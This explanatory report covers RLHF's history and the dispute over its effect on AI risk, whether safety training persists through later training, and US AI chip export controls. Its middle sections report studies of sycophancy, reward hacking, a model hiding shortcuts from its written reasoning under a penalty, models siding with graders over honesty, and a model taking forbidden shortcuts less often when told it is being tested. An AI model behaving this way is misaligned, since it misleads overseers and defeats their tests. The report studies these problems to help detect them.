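Developers can reduce flattery once they measure it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than the previous version, though it was too discouraging or moralising slightly more often. Flattery therefore seems to be a recurring side effect that developers have to keep checking for, rather than permanent damage.

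### The method's place in 2026

Lambert writes that RLHF is now "just one piece of post-training", the stages that follow pretraining. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this has become the dominant approach for models that reason at length or carry out tasks.

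Developers increasingly use written criteria to score work that no program can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how another AI model judges an answer on each criterion and combines the results into a reward. This removes human raters from the scoring but makes the result depend heavily on the AI judge.

People's choices still play a part in training. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a public report on the model's training and testing, says that post-training aimed to align the model with the values in a written constitution. It also mentions paid workers who help improve the company's models by choosing between answers. Because training combines these methods, it is hard to say how much of a current model's good behaviour comes from RLHF. Whether that behaviour would survive further training is a separate question.

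### The dispute over its effect on AI risk

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended the early work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In his view, the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people evaluate what a model does and train it on their evaluations. He expects simple versions to have problems, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and a model might behave well until it can do serious harm. But he writes that before 2017 most researchers thought training on human evaluations was impractically expensive, so they had little interest in those harder problems. A working basic version would let them study the problems in real systems and build better methods from the same parts.

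Some of this happened. Lambert's history includes influential studies of what goes wrong when training pushes a reward model's score too high and of how to search language models for dangerous behaviour. But Christiano concedes that the more advanced methods he had hoped to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He considers this the best argument against the value of the early work, since researchers could have waited and spent the time on something else.

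Christiano's critics mainly object that RLHF turned language models into a product. A method that makes models more useful can increase the danger if commercial success brings in money and competitors, and faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. One critic, replying to Christiano, guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

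Christiano accepted that $10 billion was plausible, given the critic's estimate of $200 to $500 billion in total AI investment. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, very advanced AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. They disagreed more about how much of this was due to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. The critic thought it would have been much harder to stop such a chatbot from saying offensive things.

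The evidence on this point is weak. OpenAI had released one GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano judged the difference real but modest. The two models may also have differed in other ways. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he called commercially unviable because it behaved so badly in early 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, but others replied that it seemed badly trained even for a model that learned by imitation. InstructGPT's 73 per cent win rate suggests that RLHF added something substantial, though it measures raters' preferences rather than sales.

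Christiano also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable. Another commenter replied that if so, the early alignment work achieved nothing, and if not, it did harm by speeding up AI. As Christiano pointed out, this reply overlooks the value of having a method sooner. It also assumes that any benefits were smaller than the harm. But having a method sooner can also do harm by bringing commercial pressure sooner.

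A second objection is that RLHF hides problems. Critics assume that training on approval removes only the faults people notice, and that developers look for deeper solutions only when they see failures. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes the concern that a model will learn whatever wins approval, "even if that means deceiving you". Christiano replied that without RLHF, developers would have covered up visible faults in other ways, and that researchers can still study models trained without it. He added that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading the people who judge them.

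The GPT-4o case partly supports both sides. Users' approval hid a fault from OpenAI's tests, but the failure became public within days and led the company to start testing for flattery. The case provides little evidence about faults that users could not recognise even after release.

### What human preference could have revealed

Raters' choices in 2022 were a good early sign that people would want to use these models. The choices also contained evidence of the flattery problem, but an average win rate could not show it. To find it, later researchers had to compare choices on prompts where the user was wrong.

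Approval was a surrogate for good advice, and flattery raised approval while making the advice worse. Similarly, the heart rhythm drugs in CAST improved a marker while increasing deaths. RLHF adds a difficulty because training optimizes for answers that raise the surrogate. Christiano and colleagues saw a version of this problem in 2017 and found that collecting new human comparisons during training kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

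People also began to use the models differently. Only 8 per cent of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data were for chat, but by 2025 OpenAI had noticed many people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A preference for pleasant answers matters more when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine than when they ask how to phrase an advertisement.

Comparing answers could not have predicted the effects on investment, competition between companies or the growth of alignment research, because those effects depended on how people and firms reacted to the product. Comparing more answers also doesn't reveal faults that raters can't detect.

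### Why there is no control group

Researchers can measure what RLHF does to a model by comparing copies with and without it, as Shapira and colleagues did. They can't measure its effect on AI risk this way, because they can't observe what would have happened if nobody had published the 2017 paper. They also can't use companies that went without RLHF as a control group, because those companies differed in money and skill from those that used it, and competed in a market that ChatGPT had already changed.

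Any verdict therefore depends on a guess about when someone else would have developed the method. If that would have happened a year later, the early researchers deserve credit or blame only for the effects of having it a year sooner. Mexico's PROGRESA posed a similar problem once the control villages had joined, but researchers knew that the delay there was 18 months. For RLHF, Lambert's account of companies that doubted the method even after ChatGPT suggests that its adoption was less automatic than Christiano implies. But those companies accepted it within about a year, which suggests that the delay might not have been long.

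Christiano and his critic also estimated only how much ChatGPT sped up AI, not how much RLHF reduced the risk from AI. Speeding up AI by a few weeks could be well worth it if RLHF led to a much better understanding of how to align advanced AI, but it could be a pure loss if the method fails on systems whose work people can't judge. Nine years of results from weaker models have not settled which is closer to the truth.

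## Whether safety training survives later training

Developers usually keep training a model after it behaves well. They may train it to write better code or carry out longer tasks, and businesses that use the model may fine-tune it for their own purposes. The long run for safety training is therefore the rest of the model's training and use, and the effects of safety training can fade within weeks.

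### Agents that learned to ask first

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents, language models that act through tools such as email or a database. The test had 144 tasks in which another model simulated the tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but left something out. In one, a user asked the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin without giving the new dose. One model guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the patient's record. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose.

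Plaut used four openly available models whose developers had already given them safety training. AI judges scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. The models averaged only about 1.3 for safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity, which suggests that the developers' training had not carried over to tasks of this kind.

Plaut gave the models new safety training, then trained them to be helpful, and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

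persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A value of 1 means that the helpfulness training undid none of the gain, and 0 means that it undid all of it. Suppose a model scores 2.5 after safety training, 1.0 after helpfulness training and 2.26 after both. Its persistence is

(2.26 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0) = 0.84

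The scores in this example are invented, but 84 per cent is the average Plaut found. The two columns below differ in how far the training could move a model from its starting point.

| Model | Looser limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% |
| Phi 4 | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% |
| Average | 84% | 84% |

This measure differs slightly from the persistence rate in the studies of schools. The numerator is a true long-run effect, since both copies of the model had helpfulness training and only one had safety training first. The denominator is the difference between a safety-trained copy and a helpfulness-trained one, rather than an untrained one. If the model in the example started at 1.3, safety training raised its score by 1.2 at first, and the later gap between the copies was 1.26. None of the effect would have faded, even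 though the safety-trained copy's score fell from 2.5 to 2.26.

When Plaut reversed the order, safety training wiped out nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness. On average, only 11 per cent survived under the looser limit and 4 per cent under the tighter one. Weak helpfulness training could explain both results, because it would leave an earlier safety gain intact and would also be easy to override. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out.

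None of the trained models became both safe and helpful, even when Plaut trained them on both at once. The safer a model became, the less helpful it was, so a company that wanted a more helpful agent would have a reason to keep training it. Plaut tested only one round of later training. If every round preserved 84 per cent of the remaining safety gain, about half the original gain would be left after four rounds and 17 per cent after ten.

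### A few contrary examples

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of safety training were much less durable. In midtraining, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, developers train the model on many documents about how it should behave, hoping it will learn the underlying principles and apply them in situations that nobody demonstrated.

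The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. In midtraining, some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In a second version, it replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive to the one from midtraining. The table shows how often the largest model followed its midtraining motive after fine-tuning when the two motives conflicted.

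| Motive in midtraining | All examples fit both motives | 2% favour the opposite motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The 2 per cent figure understates the strength of the contrary evidence. The other 98 per cent of the examples fitted both motives, so only these 164 gave any later evidence about which motive to follow. Still, a developer could easily include a few such examples by accident.

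Conversation would not have revealed the change, because models trained with and without the contrary examples showed equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate. But when making choices, the model trained on the contrary examples abandoned the charter more often as following it required giving up more.

Midtraining also helped only partly with the two of the charter's seven rules that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. It raised compliance with those rules from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The type of later training mattered too. In another model, midtraining increased charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

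Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods. Baines and colleagues also cite mixed results from the companies. Anthropic researchers found similar training could still improve behaviour after reinforcement learning, while OpenAI researchers found that its effects tended to disappear when a model learned to reason at length.

The two studies' results probably differ because of the training that followed the safety training. Plaut's later examples rewarded finishing the task, but in that data an attempt's helpfulness was almost unrelated to its safety, so the examples did little to train caution away. The contrary examples in the trading world directly rewarded breaking the charter. Plaut also taught safety on the same kind of task that the models faced later, whereas midtraining taught it mainly through documents.

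### Behaviour that resists change

Some behaviour is hard to change even when a customer has a legitimate reason to change it. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, asked two small models to decide which of 500 medical claims a website should remove. They then gave the models a looser or a stricter policy and counted only the claims on which the new policy disagreed with the model's first decision:

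override success = decisions the model changed / decisions the new policy required it to change

Llama 3.1 8B made 109 of the 157 changes required by the looser policy (69 per cent), but only 35 of the 343 required by the stricter one (10 per cent). Across the other tests, which included a second model and decisions about hate speech, override success ranged from 48 to 80 per cent.

Fine-tuning the models on examples of the new policy raised Llama's score from 10 per cent to 45 per cent. But in six of the eight tests, the fine-tuned models made fewer of the required changes than models that had only read the policy. For three of those six, the researchers had only about a third of the training examples they had planned to use, so poor data may partly explain the decline.

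In this study, the behaviour hardest to change was allowing doubtful medical claims, so persistence is not always good for safety. Earlier training may also not be the cause of that persistence. A small model may misjudge which claims lack evidence, and it would then fail to apply the stricter policy even if it generally followed instructions.

### Elasticity and memory

In 2024, Ji and colleagues proposed that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to make them spring back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, restate the idea as a formula in which the pull of each set of training data is proportional to

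size of the dataset × change in the model's distance from it

The distance between a model and a dataset is how much the model's predictions differ from the data. If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the safety data, it pulls on the model a thousand times as strongly for the same change in distance. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models this way, and a measure of how securely they refused harmful requests fell to 73 and 78 per cent of its original value. When the researchers selected fine-tuning examples that required only moderate changes to the model, the measure fell only to 83 and 88 per cent.

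The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because in the trading world 164 examples had more effect than midtraining on 190 million tokens (words or fragments of words). What the later examples rewarded and how directly they related to the task seem to have mattered more.

Another explanation concerns how much of its earlier experience a model keeps using. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, describe an idealised agent that keeps a tally of what people have rewarded. In a situation where people always reward following a rule, and later training rewards only finishing the task, the simplest version gives

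chance of breaking the rule = (1 + *n*) / (2 + *h* + *n*)

where *h* is the number of earlier cases and *n* the number of later ones. After 100 earlier cases, the chance is about 1 per cent. It rises to 11 per cent after 12 later cases and 50 per cent after 100.

In this model, more safety training delays a complete reversal much more than it delays the first lapse. An evaluator who checks one decision per case will probably have seen a violation after 12 later cases if *h* is 100, and after 37 if *h* is 1,000. Ten times as much safety training therefore makes the first violation take only about three times as long to appear. Checking 100 copies of the agent at once would reveal a violation about ten times sooner.

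An agent that forgets does worse. If each new case moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever was just rewarded, then within seven later cases it breaks the rule more than half the time, no matter how long its earlier training lasted.

Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks on each situation about 139 times with rewards that reflected human judgements, followed by about 21 times with rewards only for finishing the task. A network that kept replaying its old examples broke firm rules 12 per cent of the time by the end, close to the 14 per cent that the formula gives. Networks that learned only from the newest example broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after fewer than four cases per situation in the second stage.

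Replay also preserves bad habits. When the task-only training came first, the network with replay still broke the rules about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 rounds of human rewards. Without replay, the rate fell below that level within about 30 rounds.

These networks are tiny, and the researchers don't claim that language models work the same way. Plaut's models kept most of their safety gain even though the later training replayed no safety examples. That training did penalise the models for moving away from their safety-trained versions, which might have served a similar purpose. Plaut thinks the penalty does not explain the result, because an equal penalty allowed a much larger change during the safety training.

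### How this compares with fadeout in people

Head Start's effects may have lasted longer where later schools were better funded. Similarly, a model's safety training seems to last longer when later training does not contradict it. Replaying old safety examples during later training is a bit like continuing a preschool programme into primary school, but a developer can do it cheaply and repeat exactly the same lessons.

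A preschool's effect shrinks mainly because the control group catches up, whereas a model's safety training can fade because later training changes the model's behaviour. A copy of the model that did not get the safety training does not catch up unless somebody trains it. Time alone causes no fadeout, because a model's weights stay the same between rounds of training.

Measuring later effects is also much quicker for models than for children. Hart and colleagues found signs that results a year or two after a childhood programme predicted adult outcomes better than results on its last day. For a model, a developer can run the equivalent test within weeks, by checking safety after the next stage of training. But the test is useful only if the model behaves similarly elsewhere, and some kinds of training reduce that similarity.

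### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. A coding model might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, a kind of shortcut researchers call reward hacking. How often a model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning is a convenient surrogate for how often it takes one.

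Google found that this surrogate can fail. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61 per cent rarer during the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. The share of its shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

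If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone tracking only the wording would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse.

Google also looked at a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. The model in that run mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the other model to stop mentioning them. It was a small run and not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

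As in the heart drug trial, the marker improved but the outcome was worse. But here the training acted on the marker directly. The model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning shortcuts, even if it still took them. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### When training favours pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model can score well either by doing what its developer wants or by working out what its grader rewards. Both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

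Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy of each on documents saying the reverse. They then gave the copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

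The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap between the copies had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version also tended to side with the grader more than the early one did across 14 other coding tests, on programming style.

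These figures can illustrate how a test might mislead. Suppose a safety test makes it obvious that the grader rewards honesty, but in 30 per cent of real tasks the model has learned to expect rewards for finishing at any cost.

| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its promise in the safety test | 76% | 91% |
| Keeps its promise when finishing seems to pay | 60% | 13% |
| Average over real tasks | 71% | 68% |

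The late version does better on the test but worse in use. With these numbers, the ranking reverses once about a quarter of real tasks seem to reward finishing at any cost. Nobody knows the real share, so the example shows only that a reversal is possible. The documents also seem to have made the models more honest in general, so the gaps are more reliable than the levels. The run left out safety training, so the results don't show how often the released o3 would have broken a promise.

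Reinforcement learning can spread a habit that nobody meant to reward if the habit is correlated with success. Suppose a model looks for clues about the grading in 20 per cent of its attempts, and these succeed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the others. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its success rate, the habit appears in 23 per cent of attempts after one round and 61 per cent after ten. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a similar rule, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in a simple simulation. Traits correlated with reward spread as the equation predicted, but a trait that appeared in no attempts could not spread.

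Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Training reinforces a trick that works in one kind of task only on that kind of task, whereas working out what the grader wants can help almost everywhere. This is awkward for developers because adding varied situations is a standard way to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson.

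Safety training may not solve the problem either. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising bad behaviour could teach a model that follows graders what they reward in particular situations, without changing its general tendency to follow them. Its test scores would then improve even if it behaved no better when there was no grader.

There are early signs that a recent model behaves differently when it is told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent of the time when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. On this task, an evaluator who announced the test would therefore have missed about four fifths of the model's shortcuts. The previous version took the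 shortcut 57 per cent of the time without the announcement and 53 per cent with it. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

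## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them. It wants to keep China from using advanced AI for military purposes, and many supporters also hope to preserve the American lead in AI. So far the controls have left Chinese companies with less computing power than they wanted, but a trade policy may take a decade to show its full effect. The controls may also be pushing China to build a chip industry that will one day free it from American suppliers, in which case they would increase China's computing power in the long run.

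Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia and made in Taiwan. Each chip combines processors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed the processors data quickly. Analysts compare chips by measuring their processing power in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the power of one Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022.

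### How the rules changed

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and extends them to more chips |
| December 2024 | It adds limits on high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, but China then limits H20 imports |
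| January 2026 | It starts to consider applications to export the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China, and a new US rule takes effect |

Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August 2026, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, then said it had no plans to ship more. A new US rule that came into force on 19 November tightens control over access to advanced computing outside the US, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

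By then China was also restricting chip imports. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports.

### Smuggling and stockpiles

The black market gives some idea of how scarce the chips became. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. In one reported case, about 2,000 chips originally priced at about $50 million sold for $103 million.

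The true total could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. A gap in customs records may be another sign of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Even so, only about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 per cent in the US. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. This estimate excludes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's computing power, 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The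 lower one includes smuggled chips and access to Western cloud services.

These figures measure outcomes rather than the policy's effects, because nobody can observe how much computing power China would have had without the controls. High black-market prices suggest it would have had much more. These prices also give Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to expand.

Stockpiling delayed the effect of the memory limits. Before the limits began in December 2024, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Someone judging the limits by Huawei's 2025 output would have concluded that they had little effect.

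### Chinese chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates, in millions. The last row assumes that Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 0.88 | 23 |
| H100-equivalents, 2028 | about 1 | nearly 100 |

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of an H100. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled parts. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

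Processors seem to be less of a bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, could produce tens of millions of them a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward its plans for new chips while admitting that supply falls short of demand.

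This progress looks rapid compared with Huawei's starting point, but small compared with Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures imply that the output Huawei could support with Chinese-made HBM will grow eightfold, from about 0.12 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's output is set to quadruple over the same period, and Huawei would still produce only about 1 per cent as much.

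Huawei has already largely replaced Nvidia in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's chips now outsell Nvidia's there. But Huawei may have won these sales because Nvidia was absent, rather than because its own chips are better.

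### Chinese models

Chinese laboratories did not fall steadily behind after 2022. According to DW, they went from being up to five years behind the US to a few months behind. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months.

More recent measures show conflicting trends. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models were 6 per cent behind American ones in June 2026, the smallest gap it had recorded, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By December, the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 28 per cent below the American leader's 65, according to 祁 (2026), *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?").

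Part of the change came from revisions to the test. In October, Artificial Analysis had added more questions on software engineering and scientific research, and more unpublished questions. The same Chinese model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. 祁 still thinks the new test may reveal a gap that older tests missed, because it is closer to the work people now want from AI.

The number of chips in China is a weak surrogate for the quality of its models. Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, find more efficient methods, or train their models on the answers American models give (distillation). American companies are now trying to prevent distillation, so a wider gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 would not necessarily be due to the chip controls.

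### The case that the controls buy time

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power largely determines who has the best AI. Chinese laboratories have succeeded with far fewer chips, which is evidence against a simple version of this claim. But the claim may become truer as companies use AI to do more of their research, because the AI doing that research also needs chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the American lead may already be growing for this reason.

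The argument also requires that China cannot soon make the missing chips itself, and the evidence for this is much stronger. SMIC lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even in an optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's forecast output for 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

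Finally, the delay has to come at a useful time. A lead of a few years is worth a great deal if powerful AI arrives during it and the US uses the time well, perhaps to make the technology safer, but much less if powerful AI arrives after China has caught up. Chip statistics can't show when powerful AI will arrive or how well the US will use its lead.

### The case that they build a rival

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The argument deserves an answer on its merits, even though Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake.

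The argument's first premise is that Chinese companies would have kept buying American chips if they could. This is plausible, since these companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train one model on Huawei's chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

IFP, an American think tank, replies that Beijing would have created demand for Chinese chips anyway. In 2015, well before the controls, China announced targets for making more of its own chips, and in 2026 it held back purchases of H200s that Washington was willing to allow. Critics of the controls can answer that Beijing did so because it had learned from the controls that depending on American chips was dangerous. We can't infer from China's behavior after four years of restrictions how it would have behaved without them.

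The critics then argue that guaranteed customers will make Chinese chips better. Laboratories that have to use Huawei's hardware find its faults, Huawei fixes them, and more laboratories can then use it. Epoch AI considers this process possible but still at an early stage. Reuters reported that DeepSeek V4 was trained partly on Huawei chips, which seemed to be a sign of this process. But Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that Huawei did not specify which of the several stages of training used its chips.

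Export limits on chips increase demand for Chinese substitutes, but Chinese factories can't make many more chips if they lack the tools and memory. Limits on tools and memory therefore hold back the substitutes, though they also give China a reason to develop its own tools. A government could relax one set of limits and keep the other.

If the critics are right, Chinese chips will eventually be good and plentiful enough to end China's dependence on US chips, and the US will lose the sales and the influence that came with them. The table lists what each side of the debate should expect to see by 2030.

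| By 2030 | If the controls buy lasting time | If they build a rival industry |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's computing output | A small fraction of Nvidia's | Closing in on Nvidia's, beyond Epoch AI's optimistic scenario |
| Memory | Chinese chipmakers still need smuggled HBM or slower substitutes | Chinese factories supply enough HBM |
| Training the best Chinese models | Mostly on Nvidia chips, smuggled or rented | Entirely on Chinese chips |
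| Chinese buyers offered both | Choose Nvidia | Often choose Huawei |
| Other countries | Buy few Chinese chips | Buy them in large numbers |

If Huawei does poorly in 2030, the critics' argument could still hold over a longer period, because Huawei plans to release its first AI chip with stacked layers of processors only that year. Epoch AI thinks China's own advanced chip-printing machines will probably come even later.

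### American satellites, 1999 to 2014

An earlier American export control, on commercial satellites, has run its full course. In the mid-1990s, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and American companies helped to investigate. Congress feared that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles, so from March 1999 it subjected commercial satellites to the same export rules as weapons. Manufacturers then needed a munitions licence to sell even to allies, and China could no longer launch satellites that contained American parts.

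European companies saw an opportunity, and by 2005 a Chinese rocket had launched a European satellite marketed as free of controlled American components. According to an industry figure that reformers often quoted, the American share of the world satellite market fell from about 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. In 2013 Congress allowed commercial satellites to be taken off the munitions list, and most were removed in November 2014, though sales to China remained banned.

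The satellite export controls probably reduced American companies' sales, but by how much is disputed. The usual comparison starts four years before the rules began, so it includes any earlier decline. Orders also collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger companies with government support. The market was also small. In a year with 20 orders for large commercial satellites, each order accounts for 5 percentage points of market share.

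The controls were meant to protect missile technology, and market share also does not show whether they did. China's rockets had no failed launches between 1996 and 2009, but that streak began before the controls and may have been partly due to the earlier American advice.

The satellite case shows that foreign buyers may switch within about six years when another supplier is ready. Chinese AI companies have no such supplier, because Huawei cannot meet demand and the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, have also restricted sales to China. Substitution should therefore be slower for chips than for satellites. But China is a much larger customer than the foreign satellite buyers were, and its government is willing to pay for an alternative.

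### Why the early data cannot settle it

No other country makes a good control group for China, because none has a similar mix of AI talent, industrial subsidies and rivalry with the US. Extending China's own trend from before 2022 is no better, because the boom that followed ChatGPT would have changed Chinese demand for chips even without export controls.

The intervention has also kept changing. Nobody can now measure the ten-year effect of the October 2022 rules, because the US began replacing them after one year. Each change affected behaviour in advance, as the memory stockpile shows. It is also unclear how long the present rules will last.

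A few years of data can reveal little about the long-run effect of export controls. Suppose that without controls, China would have 10 units of computing power, growing by 30 per cent a year. The controls cut this to 3 units, but it then grows by more than 30 per cent a year because a domestic industry develops.

| | Grows 40% a year | Grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Units after 2 years | 5.9 | 6.8 |
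| Years until China has more than it would have had without controls | 16 | 8 |

After two years, the two cases differ by only 15 per cent. Estimates of China's computing power are too rough to detect that difference, partly because the scale of smuggling is so uncertain. If powerful AI arrives in the fifth year, China will have less computing power in both cases than it would have had without the controls. If it arrives in the twelfth, China will have less in the slower case but more in the faster one.

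## Whether policies last, from close referendums to AI safety commitments

The US government has revised its chip export controls so often that nobody can measure the ten-year effect of the original rules. If most policies changed that quickly, winning a vote or securing a promise would matter little in the long run. Evidence from American ballot measures suggests that laws usually last much longer. AI companies' safety promises are much newer, and some of the most demanding have already changed.

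### Why a close vote works like a lottery

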